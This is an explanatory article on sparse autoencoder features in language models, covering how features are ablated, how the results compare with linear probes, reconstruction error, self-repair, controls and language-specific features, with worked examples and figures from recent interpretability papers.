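# Sparse autoencoder features as causal units: ablation tests, comparison with probes, and transfer across domains

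## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what would make it a causal unit?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector of activations, which people cannot interpret directly, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction in the list is a feature. Many features respond to something a person can describe, such as Arabic script or strings of DNA letters, so researchers use them to explain a model's behaviour and sometimes to change it. Both uses assume that the model's output depends on the feature, but a feature can closely track something in the text without affecting the output. A feature counts as a causal unit when removing it changes the model's behaviour in a specific and repeatable way. Testing this requires a different experiment from the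 one used to label the feature.

### The residual stream and the dictionary

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. A layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give an equation for one layer that, leaving out normalisation, comes to this:

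h_new = h_old + Attn(h_old) + MLP(h_old + Attn(h_old))

At each layer, the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the blocks have added so far. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ablate a single term, which means subtracting it and running the later layers on what remains.

It is hard to choose units for describing a network's computation because the obvious candidates, single neurons, mostly respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, which is the usual explanation, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few concepts are present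 at once.

An SAE is an attempt to recover those combinations. Its encoder turns the activation vector h into a list of feature activations f, most of them zero:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Here σ is a function that sets small or negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

ĥ = Σ f_i d_i + b_dec

Each d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, a fixed vector, and f_i is how strongly the feature is present at this token. The dictionary has many more features than the stream has coordinates. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 16,384 features per layer for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google whose stream has 2,304 coordinates.

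In the basic method, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|f_i|. The first term measures reconstruction error, the second penalises feature activations, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Designers usually fix the decoder directions d_i at unit length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every f_i and lengthening every d_i, without making the activations sparser.

SAE variants differ mostly in how they keep f sparse. The basic version uses a ReLU, which zeroes negative values, together with the penalty above, which also makes feature activations smaller than they should be. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and leaves values above it unchanged. Matryoshka SAEs nest several dictionaries, so that a small first group of features is trained to reconstruct the model's activation alone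 and larger groups refine it. Ablating a feature subtracts f_i d_i, so the choice of variant affects both the size of that product and which features exist to ablate.

The SAE's copy ĥ never matches the activation h exactly, and the difference, h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. In the first version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that this error accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in their SAEs. Yet deleting the error terms from the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance, so the error contains something the model needs that no feature captures.

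The SAE's training objective doesn't refer to the model's output, either. The SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations using few active features. Bricken and colleagues point out that these features could in theory reflect only structure in the training text, with no bearing on what the network does. They also saw an advantage in leaving the output out of training, because a feature's effects on the output can then serve as an independent check.

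### What a label is evidence of

Training a sparse autoencoder produces features without names. The most common way to name one is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and have a person or another language model describe what those passages share. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this method MaxAct. Researchers often then test the description by using it to predict whether the feature will be active on passages the labeller has not seen.

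The Arabic-script feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* shows how good this evidence can be. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25 percent at the weakest activations and 98 percent at activations above 5. However, the feature was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature was active instead. So a concept can be spread over several features even when a label describes the main one very well, which will complicate any attempt to remove the concept by removing that feature.

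All of this concerns inputs. A label of this kind predicts when the feature will be active, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, class it as evidence of association, which leaves the feature's causal role unconfirmed. They also cite work in which automatic labelling scored well on random structure, so a high score is weaker support than it looks even for the claim about inputs. (Labels can mislead in other ways too, especially on text unlike the text that produced them.)

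Other labels are based on a feature's output, and are found by multiplying its decoder direction by the model's output word embeddings and listing the words it would make more likely. This is closer to a causal claim, but it is calculated from the weights alone, without changing anything in a running model. Bricken and colleagues note that it could overstate a feature's influence if the effect is too small to matter at realistic activations, if other features have already made those words very unlikely, or if the linear treatment of the normalisation step is poor. They therefore also ablated the Arabic feature on real passages. The model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens and better at predicting a full stop, which other scripts share.

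That result is clean, but the setting was easy. The model had a single layer, and the SAE worked on its MLP activations, where a feature affects the output almost linearly. In a deep model, many layers lie between a residual stream feature at layer 10 and the output, and they can amplify the effect of removing the feature or compensate for it.

### Linear probes

Linear probes are an older and simpler alternative to SAEs. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label. For a yes-or-no property, it computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation vector. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples, such as sentences marked true or false, until the sign of the score matches the label. The language model's weights stay fixed.

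High probe accuracy shows that the information can be decoded from that layer, but even this claim needs controls. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that probes recover a good deal from networks with random weights, so raw accuracy means little without a baseline. Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe on scrambled labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracting that score from its accuracy on the real labels. Linear probes do fairly well on this test and more complex probes do less well, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

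A probe's accuracy, however high, cannot show whether the model uses the information. The probe and the model are trained separately, and the probe's success does not depend on what the later layers do with h. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where every example had the same value of some property, so the property could not help with the task. They found that probes could learn to predict it anyway. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between available and used information as well established.

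*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on final-layer activations recovered the right answer in 73.9 percent of trials where the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The paper describes the right answer as present but not used. "Not used enough" might be safer, since the correct value could have influenced the output but been outweighed by something else. Either way, the answer recovered from the activations poorly predicted what the model would output.

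For each feature, the encoder computes a weighted sum of h plus a constant and then applies a threshold. This has the same form as a linear probe, but it isn't trained on labels. Showing that a feature is active on Arabic and inactive elsewhere therefore provides the same kind of evidence as a probe's accuracy. Ablation tests the other half of the feature, the decoder direction, by measuring what changes when that vector is removed from the sum of decoder vectors.

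### Four claims

Anyone who calls a feature a causal unit is making several claims together. They need different evidence, and each can hold where another fails.

1. The feature detects a concept. It is active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent.
2. Removing the feature changes the model's behaviour.
3. The change is specific to the concept, and unrelated behaviour stays as it was.
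4. The change recurs in new contexts, including other phrasings, tasks and kinds of text.

Labels and probe-like tests bear on the first claim only. For the second, Barez and colleagues define an intervention effect. Choose a number M that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the correct next word. Run the model on a prompt x as it is, run it again with the feature removed, and subtract:

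s(x) = M(model on x) − M(model on x without the feature)

Averaging s(x) over many prompts gives the effect on that behaviour. An average well away from zero supports the second claim, but it can also arise because removing any sizeable vector from the stream may do some damage. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the result with that for random components of matched size.

For the third claim they divide the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. A value near 1 means that the damage stayed where it should. The ratio is only as good as the controls, though. An experimenter who tests an Arabic feature against arithmetic and never against Persian will get a flattering number. (The word "specificity" also has two uses in this literature. Bricken and colleagues apply it to activation, meaning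 that the concept is usually there when the feature is on, which belongs to the first claim.)

The fourth claim is that s(x) keeps its sign and approximate size on prompts from a different domain. An average over one test set cannot show this, even if the set is large.

Published work often fails to separate claims about decoding from claims about causes. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the evidence behind them and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supports. They attribute this to the field's loose vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings, which seems fair. Readers can take ordinary words like "encodes" and "represents" as claims about either decoding or causes.

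### Necessary, sufficient and contributory causes

The second claim is also ambiguous, because "changes the behaviour" can describe different causal roles. Suppose three friends push a car out of the mud. If it took all three, each friend was necessary, and the car would have stayed stuck if one had gone home. If any of them could have managed alone, each was sufficient but not necessary, and sending one home would have made no visible difference. Most likely, two friends could have pushed the car out, but more slowly. In that case each friend was a contributory cause, and how much each one contributed depended on who else was pushing and how deep the mud was.

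Ablation means removing a feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the feature may have played no part in the behaviour, or it may have contributed while other features were enough to produce the behaviour without it. Later layers also sometimes compensate for the removal, which researchers call self-repair. Steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, is closer to a test of sufficiency because it checks whether the addition produces the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues warn that a positive result doesn't show the feature is necessary, since other routes to the same behaviour may exist.

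Strict necessity seems to be rare in language models, which Barez and colleagues attribute to distributed representations and redundant pathways. They propose a graded score, the fraction of performance lost when a component is removed. On this scale, a feature whose removal reduces performance by a fifth is a contributory cause, even if researchers call it necessary. Cho and colleagues, for example, call features "necessary" when deleting them lowers the model's score for a particular token. With one family of SAEs, that token nearly always stayed within a factor of two of its old rank, so those features are contributory rather than strictly necessary.

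### From dictionaries to feature circuits

Dictionary learning, the general problem of writing signals as sparse sums from a learned list, is older than language models. Olshausen and Field applied it to natural images in the 1990s, and Yun and colleagues applied it to the residual stream of a language model in 2021. The SAE version became popular in the autumn of 2023 with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and, weeks later, *Towards Monosemanticity*. *Towards Monosemanticity* argued that several of its features were "functionally specific causal units", but acknowledged that those examples were chosen for ease of analysis.

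In 2024, *Sparse Feature Circuits* selected features by their estimated effect on a chosen behaviour and interpreted them afterwards, whereas earlier studies had found and named a feature before looking at its effects. For verb agreement, one of the behaviours they studied, Marks and colleagues measured the model's preference for "are" over "is". A feature's effect was the change in that preference when they changed its activation from its value on "The teacher" to its value on "The teachers". Testing many thousands of features in separate runs would have been too slow, so they used gradients to estimate all the effects at once and kept the features whose effects were above a threshold. In Gemma-2-2B, about 500 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while it took about 50,000 neurons to account for half of it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge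 that the comparison is not quite fair, because each error term is a whole vector.

They also applied the selection to a classifier they had trained on top of the small model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses. In the training biographies, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learned gender. Of the 67 features in the resulting circuit, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. On balanced data, the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance, and its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen features changed neither figure by more than 0.1 points. This is good evidence that the selected features mattered as a group, particularly for gender. Because the researchers zeroed all 55 at once, the test doesn't show how much any single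 feature mattered.

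## How is a feature removed from a running model, and what does the removal measure?

To zero a feature, as Marks and colleagues did with their 55 features, researchers edit a vector partway through a model's run on a prompt and let the run continue. The edit is one subtraction, but researchers also have to decide what to put in the feature's place, which tokens to edit, and what to compare the result with. These choices vary so much that two papers can both report ablating a feature after making quite different edits.

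### The procedure

To ablate feature i at some layer, researchers:

1. run the model on a prompt up to that layer and take the residual stream vector h at each token position;
2. pass h through the SAE's encoder to get the feature activation f_i;
3. subtract the feature's contribution, f_i d_i, from h;
4. put the edited vector back and run the remaining layers;
5. compare the output with that of an unedited run.

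Removing a set S of features changes the vector h to h − Σ f_i d_i, summed over the features in S. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. The model's weights don't change, and nothing is subtracted for a feature at tokens where it is inactive. Unlike steering, ablation has no strength to tune, because each feature's activation sets the size of the edit.

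In step 4 the later layers recompute everything from the edited vector, so the change in the output includes the effects of any other features that appeared, vanished or shifted as a result. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that, across five public pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing one feature changed which features were active downstream in 74 to 89 percent of cases, and scaling it down by a tenth did so in 19 to 25 percent. Part of this comes from the SAE rather than the model, since a slight change can swap two features near the TopK cutoff, but ablating one feature still usually changes many things in later layers.

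### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates, and that two features were active at some token. Feature 1 has decoder direction d1 = (1, 0) and activation 2. Feature 2 has direction d2 = (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5. Their contributions are (2, 0) and (3, 4), so with no bias term the SAE's reconstruction is (5, 4). The model's actual activation is h = (5.2, 3.9), which leaves a reconstruction error of (0.2, −0.1). Here are four ways to remove feature 2:

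| Edit | Resulting vector | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract its contribution from h, keeping the error | (2.2, −0.1) | 5 |
| Subtract its contribution from the reconstruction | (2, 0) | 5, starting from (5, 4) |
| Mean-ablate it to an average activation of 3 | (4.0, 2.3) | 2 |
| Project d2 out of h | (1.456, −1.092) | 6.24 |

**The reconstruction error.** The first two results differ by exactly the error. Researchers who keep the error can use the model's ordinary run as the baseline. If they drop it, they need another baseline, because comparing (2, 0) with h would mix the removal of feature 2 with the replacement of h by an imperfect copy. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies the effects of single features by comparing two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without. The edit is then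 (−3, −4), the same as when the error stays in, but its effect can differ because the starting point is different and later layers are nonlinear.

Hoang and colleagues kept the error in their accuracy tests, and this seems the better default. Marks and colleagues found that deleting the error damages the model, and an effect measured in a damaged model may not hold in the intact one. But keeping the error may also keep part of the feature. If a sparsity penalty had shrunk feature 2's activation from 5.5 to 5, the missing 0.5 d2 would be in the error and would remain after the ablation.

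Zero-ablation subtracts the feature's whole contribution, while mean-ablation subtracts only its departure from an average. If the feature's activation is 5 and the average is 3, mean-ablation subtracts (5 − 3) d2, or (1.2, 1.6). Zero-ablation tests what the model does without the feature, and mean-ablation tests what it does when the feature is no longer informative about this particular prompt. A feature that was active at about the same level on every prompt could therefore be essential to the model and show almost no effect under mean-ablation.

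Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write the mean-ablation edit at each token position as (r − f_i) d_i, where r is the reference value. On a prompt where the feature is off, mean-ablation therefore adds it. In the example, it would add 3 d2, or (1.8, 2.4), to a vector that contained none of feature 2. The edit therefore depends on the choice of reference prompts. Marks and colleagues averaged separately at each position when they tested agreement circuits. This makes sense for sentences built on one template, where the third word always plays the same role, but it would make little sense for ordinary text.

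Projecting out d2 means subtracting (h·d2) d2, which removes everything in the vector that points along d2, not only feature 2's contribution. h·d2 is 6.24, although feature 2's activation is only 5. Feature 1 adds 1.2 of the extra 1.24 because its direction overlaps with d2, and the error adds the other 0.04. Projection therefore removes some of feature 1 as well, and the first coordinate falls to 1.456, compared with 2.2 when only feature 2's contribution is subtracted. It also changes the vector at tokens where feature 2 is inactive, if anything else there points partly along d2.

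Projection suits a linear probe, which has a direction but no activation of its own. Tiwari and colleagues used it to remove the whole direction of a truth probe. It usually removes too much when the target is an SAE feature. Subtraction is more selective, but it does not fully erase the information, since a probe along d2 would still give a readout of 1.24 after feature 2 was subtracted.

Studies differ in the token positions they ablate. In their accuracy tests, Hoang and colleagues ablated only at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Guo and colleagues edited every position after the first, and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes subtracting the feature at every token. A feature active on a name early in the prompt can still affect the answer, because attention in later layers can copy information forward. Ablating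 only at the last position misses this effect. Editing the earlier positions as well captures it, but the larger edit can also damage the model's general processing of the prompt, which then looks like an effect on the behaviour under study.

Two SAEs trained from different random starting points may divide the same concept differently, and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* allows up to eight features of one SAE to stand in for a single feature of another. If a concept is split across several features, removing only one of those features will understate how much the concept matters. Single removals also understate importance when features are redundant. If either of two features is enough to produce an answer, removing both has a much larger effect than the two single removals added together.

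Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, removed whole blocks from MambaVision, an image classifier that mixes attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Removing all the blocks of one kind did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone. Blocks are much larger units than SAE features, so the ratio won't apply to features, but adding up single-feature effects to predict the effect of removing several at once looks unsafe in general.

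### Measuring the change

Accuracy is the easiest measure to interpret, but it is coarse. An ablation can reduce a model's near certainty in the right answer to a slight preference without changing its accuracy. The logit difference detects this change. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the log of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Tiwari and colleagues used logit(True) − logit(False) when they had the chat model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judge factual statements. This measure covers only those two tokens, so it would not register an ablation that lowered both logits equally and promoted a third token.

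The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer changes, whether for better or worse. It can be high even when accuracy is unchanged, if as many wrong answers become right as right answers become wrong. It also depends on how close the model was to changing its answer before the feature was removed, which makes flip rates hard to compare between sets of prompts.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens before and after the ablation. It equals Σ p log(p/q), where p is the probabilities before and q those after, and it is zero when nothing has changed and has no upper limit. It measures how much the output changed but not in what direction, so it is most useful for checking side effects. Tiwari and colleagues ablated a feature set and found that many answers changed, with a mean KL divergence of 0.11 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural).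 They took this to mean that the rest of the distribution was largely intact.

These measures can give different results for the same edit. In MambaVision, Kousar and Zia found small block-specific effects on the log-probability of the correct class, but almost no effect on its rank among the 1,000 classes. They concluded that the blocks had changed the network's confidence more than its evidence.

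### Controls and other safeguards

Random controls differ in how much they rule out. Tiwari and colleagues ablated as many random features as there were in the target set. This is a weak control because most of an SAE's 16,384 features are inactive on any given prompt. Ablating a few at random therefore removes almost nothing, and the resulting KL divergence in this experiment was near zero.

For a stricter comparison, Hoang and colleagues drew 20 control sets of the same size for each target set, choosing features with similar activation frequency and average strength. On prompts that the intact model always answered correctly, removing the control sets lowered accuracy by an average of between 1 and 8 percentage points. Without these controls, researchers would have attributed that loss to the target features.

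Kousar and Zia also controlled for the edit itself. They took the vector that a mean-ablation would add to the stream and shuffled its coordinates, which keeps its length and point of entry but breaks its relation to what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled ablations did practically the same damage, with a 90 percent interval for the difference of −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points of accuracy. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real ablation was worse by up to 4.2 points. The comparison can therefore detect when the content of the edit matters, and most of the small damage in MambaVision came from the edit's size and location. An equivalent control for a feature would be to subtract a vector of length f_i in a random direction. Random directions are probably less like anything in the model than other features are, so it would be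 best to use both as controls.

Reporting the size of the edit as a share of the activation's length also helps. In the worked example, h has length 6.5 and the ablation removes a vector of length 5, or 77 percent, which would be drastic in a real model. The effective feature set in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment removed 5.7 percent on average. Another set of 16 features removed 13.9 percent but flipped fewer answers. This is better evidence than the random control that the effect didn't come from the size of the edit alone.

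Researchers also check that the output stays well formed, since a model that produces nonsense will fail any test. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted a flip only if the model still answered True or False, which it always did. This check rules out nonsense output, but a model that had lost all ability to judge the statements and always answered False would also pass.

Anyone who tests thousands of features and keeps those with the largest effects will pick some whose effects were large on those prompts only by chance. To avoid this, researchers can choose features on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of their statements and ablated them on the other half.

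### Activations the model never produces

An ablation is meant to show what a feature does in normal operation, but the edited vector may be one that no real text produces. In the worked example, removing feature 2 leaves a second coordinate of −0.1. If that coordinate is always above 1 on real text, the later layers receive an input unlike any in training, and their response may be poor evidence of the feature's ordinary role. This can happen even if zero is a normal value for the feature, as it is for most SAE features, because when two features always occur together, a vector with only one of them is abnormal.

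Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions push activations outside their normal range, and that SAE reconstructions are outside it even before a feature is removed. They distinguish harmless departures from pernicious ones. Adding a departure v to an activation h is harmless to a layer with weights W if Wv = 0, since W(h + v) then equals Wh and the layer's output is unchanged. A departure is pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. The model may then give the answer the researcher predicted, but through a mechanism it never uses on those inputs.

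Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that measuring how far an edited vector lies from normal ones can fail to catch interventions that work through hidden pathways. They planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and because Liu and Chen could switch them off, they knew which interventions depended on them. They scored each distance measure by how often it placed an intervention that had worked through a planted pathway farther from normal activations than one that had not, where 0.5 is chance. On a pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the interventions that relied on planted pathways tended to lie closer to normal activations than the others did.

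Liu and Chen got better results with a test further downstream, which forced later neurons to stay within their ranges on ordinary prompts and measured how much of the answer disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. On the three larger models, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination of activations was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. This is only partly reassuring, because those interventions swapped or shifted activations and did not delete SAE features.

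Zero-ablation and mean-ablation push activations outside their normal range to different degrees, and they can give opposite answers. For example, an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has a feature that is active on the second occurrence of a repeated word. Both methods were used to look for the attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, that drives this feature. Zeroing the output of head 3 cuts the feature's activation by 57 percent, which suggests that head 3 drives it. Replacing that output with its average over the same prompts raises the activation by 7 percent. Under mean-ablation, no head in the layer changes the activation by more than about 14 percent, so the test no longer shows a circuit.

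The numbers fit two explanations. Head 3 may add a roughly constant vector, with the feature depending on that constant rather than on how the head's output varies. Or a head output of exactly zero may be so unusual that it disrupts the later computation. The two methods don't always disagree, since removing head 6 lowers a different feature in the same SAE by about 30 percent under both. These results come from one layer and one SAE, but running both ablations takes little compute, and anyone making a claim that holds under only one should say which.

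### Self-repair

Self-repair can make the effect measured by ablation smaller than the feature's true effect. This may explain why the tokens Cho and colleagues tested stayed so close to their pre-ablation rank with one family of SAEs, though single ablations can't confirm it.

The standard example comes from GPT-2-small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, help the model choose "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowered the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads compensated in part, and their combined direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but froze the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by about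 another 0.57. The first ablation therefore understated how much the name movers contribute.

#### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensation is already at work before any removal, which would explain why a model has backups for damage that never happens in normal use. They studied four chat models judging statements true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for a little over half of the verdict. They then set the core's activation to a series of values and measured how later components responded.

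To put these values on one scale, let a be the core's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. With midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and contrast Δ = a′ − a, setting the activation to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The normal activation has λ = 1, the partner's has λ = −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither verdict, has λ = 0. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Zeroing it on the true statement gives λ = −4, far beyond the partner's −1. Zeroing it on the false statement gives λ = +4, which makes the "false" signal four times as strong. If the two activations had been 4.1 and 3.9, zeroing would have given λ = −40 and +40. Mean-ablation gives values nearer to 0 on average, but it also overshoots when the two activations are close together. The λ that an ablation produces therefore depends on the data and differs from one prompt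 to the next.

Ahmad and colleagues found that, for λ between −1 and 1, a later component's contribution to the verdict was approximately linear, own + γλ, where own and γ are constants for that component. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had negative slopes, which they call counterweights. A counterweight's contribution rises steadily as the core's signal weakens. It therefore rises when the core is removed because the component was already opposing the core, although the rise looks like a backup response triggered by the removal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. This favours a steady response over a switch, though they acknowledge that it doesn't exclude other smooth curves. The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word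 answer, and they chose components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights elsewhere could be quite different.

They worked with neurons and similar directions, not SAE features, but the scale suggests that sparse features are easier to ablate well. If a feature has activation 5 on one statement and 0 on its partner, then m = 2.5 and Δ = −5, and zeroing the feature gives a dose of −1, which corresponds to its value on the partner. The problem returns for features that are active on both statements, because zero is then not the feature's value on either one.

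#### Removing components together

To find the backups directly, Gong and colleagues ablated each candidate head in the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then ranked the candidates by how much more the output changed the second time. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero. This comparison can distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a head that does nothing, which no single ablation in the intact model can do because neither head has an effect there.

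The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. To check that this wasn't a general response to damage, Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads at similar depth whose removal did similar harm. The figure fell to about 40 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Freezing the top eight heads after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.90, while freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread. The method carried over only weakly to other mechanisms. Its scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was 0.12.

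Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant and Ahmad and colleagues describe them as always active, but the two accounts may be closer than they seem. The backup heads in GPT-2-small contributed 0.57 before the removal, so as a group they were already active. A component on Ahmad and colleagues' line can support the answer in the intact model and still have a negative slope, so that it supports the answer more when the name movers are removed. On either account, a single ablation measures a component's contribution minus any compensation the removal causes.

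Joint ablation is harder to apply to SAE features than to heads because there are far more features to test. Scoring each candidate takes two extra runs of the model per prompt. This is practical for the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2-small, but the SAEs that Cho and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B have about 426,000 features across its 26 layers. Testing only the features that are active on the prompt before ablation would avoid most of these runs, but it could miss some backups, because an ablation often activates features that were previously off.

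## Does removing features change what the model does?

Instead of searching hundreds of thousands of features for backups, researchers can choose a set that seems relevant to a task and remove all of it at once. Hoang and colleagues did this in Gemma-2-2B with three SAEs of about 65,000 features each, all on the residual stream after layer 12. In each of their four tasks, the prompt sets up a pattern and the model completes a new case with a single token:

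- In Literal Sequence Copying, a string of random words appears twice, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- In Word Content, the prompt assigns labels to groups of trigger words, so that "produce" and "smell" together might mean "find". The model then sees the triggers scattered among other words and has to give the label.
- PrOntoQA uses invented rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin", which the model has to apply to a new character.
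- In Token Translation, the prompt shows several English words with their German equivalents and asks for one more. This is the only task of the four that also needs vocabulary from training.

Hoang and colleagues chose the features by activity alone. A feature qualified for a task if it was active at the prompt's last token in at least 90 percent of all examples, and in nearly as large a share of each group of prompts with the same template or rule. Accuracy on the tested prompts was 100 percent before the ablation.

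| SAE | Task | Features removed | Accuracy after removal (%) | Accuracy after removing matched controls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sequence Copying | 5 | 95.7 | 98.3 |
| ReLU | Word Content | 25 | 76.5 | 93.4 |
| ReLU | PrOntoQA | 78 | 71.3 | 94.4 |
| ReLU | Translation | 27 | 89.9 | 98.7 |
| TopK | Sequence Copying | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| TopK | Word Content | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| TopK | PrOntoQA | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
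| TopK | Translation | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |
| Matryoshka | Sequence Copying | 4 | 64.3 | 95.8 |
| Matryoshka | Word Content | 14 | 19.9 | 94.7 |
| Matryoshka | PrOntoQA | 20 | 17.9 | 92.1 |
| Matryoshka | Translation | 16 | 66.0 | 97.5 |

Removing nine of the TopK SAE's 65,000 features ruined the model's performance on Word Content, while removing nine similarly active features lowered it by about 6 points. The weakest result was on sequence copying, where removing the ReLU SAE's features lowered performance by 4.3 points, compared with 1.7 for the controls. Removing more features did not reliably do more damage. On PrOntoQA, removing 78 ReLU features lowered performance by 28.7 points, while removing 20 Matryoshka features lowered it by 82.1. The ReLU SAE may spread the same function over features that the 90 percent rule misses, or its shrunken activations may leave part of the function in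 the reconstruction error, which the ablation did not remove.

The fall to 18.4 percent is the effect of removing all nine features together, so it does not show how much each one contributes. One feature may account for the whole effect while the other eight are merely active at the same time, each may contribute a ninth, or any three may be enough to sustain the behavior. Hoang and colleagues are careful not to call each feature necessary. Removing the features one at a time would reveal a single feature that accounted for the whole effect, but if any three were enough, the experimenter would have to remove at least seven at once to see a change.

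The controls vary the features but not the behaviour, so they also don't show how specific the effect is to the task. With the TopK SAE, four of the five features for sequence copying are also among the nine for Word Content, an overlap of 0.40 (shared features divided by all features in either set). The shared features may have a more general function, such as retrieving an answer from earlier in the prompt.

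*Finding the Translation Switch* reports a similar joint effect for a small set of features that are active when a model starts to translate. Ablating them led to hallucinations and off-task output. This output would count as a failure to translate on an accuracy test, even if the model had lost only the cue to begin.

### Features for particular languages

Language is convenient to study by ablation because translation changes the language of a text while keeping its content fixed. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran translated sentences in ten languages through three models. For each language, they ranked features by their average activation on that language minus their average on the others, then projected the directions of the top two out of the residual stream. The loss, which measures how badly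 the model predicts the next token, rose much more on the target language than on the others. The size of the increase varied considerably between layers.

Deng and colleagues also removed the top two French features, both together and one at a time. In some layers, removing both raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone, while on Spanish and Japanese text the joint effect was close to the sum. They call the French features synergistic, although redundancy would also produce this pattern.

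But the loss would also behave this way without any redundancy. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 90 percent and each of two features independently adds 2 to its logit. Removing one feature raises the loss by 0.49, and removing both raises it by 1.85, almost twice the sum of the separate increases. When the effects are small, as they mostly were on Japanese, the loss changes almost linearly with the logit, so the effects roughly add up. Comparing logits would help separate the two explanations.

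*LangFIR* (2026) repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B, again removing two features per language, and the loss again rose substantially only on the target language. The exception was English, where removing the two features changed almost nothing in most layers. This may be because English is so entangled with the model's general concepts that many features carry it. If that is right, the null result reflects how the SAE divides up English and is little evidence of whether the model uses the information.

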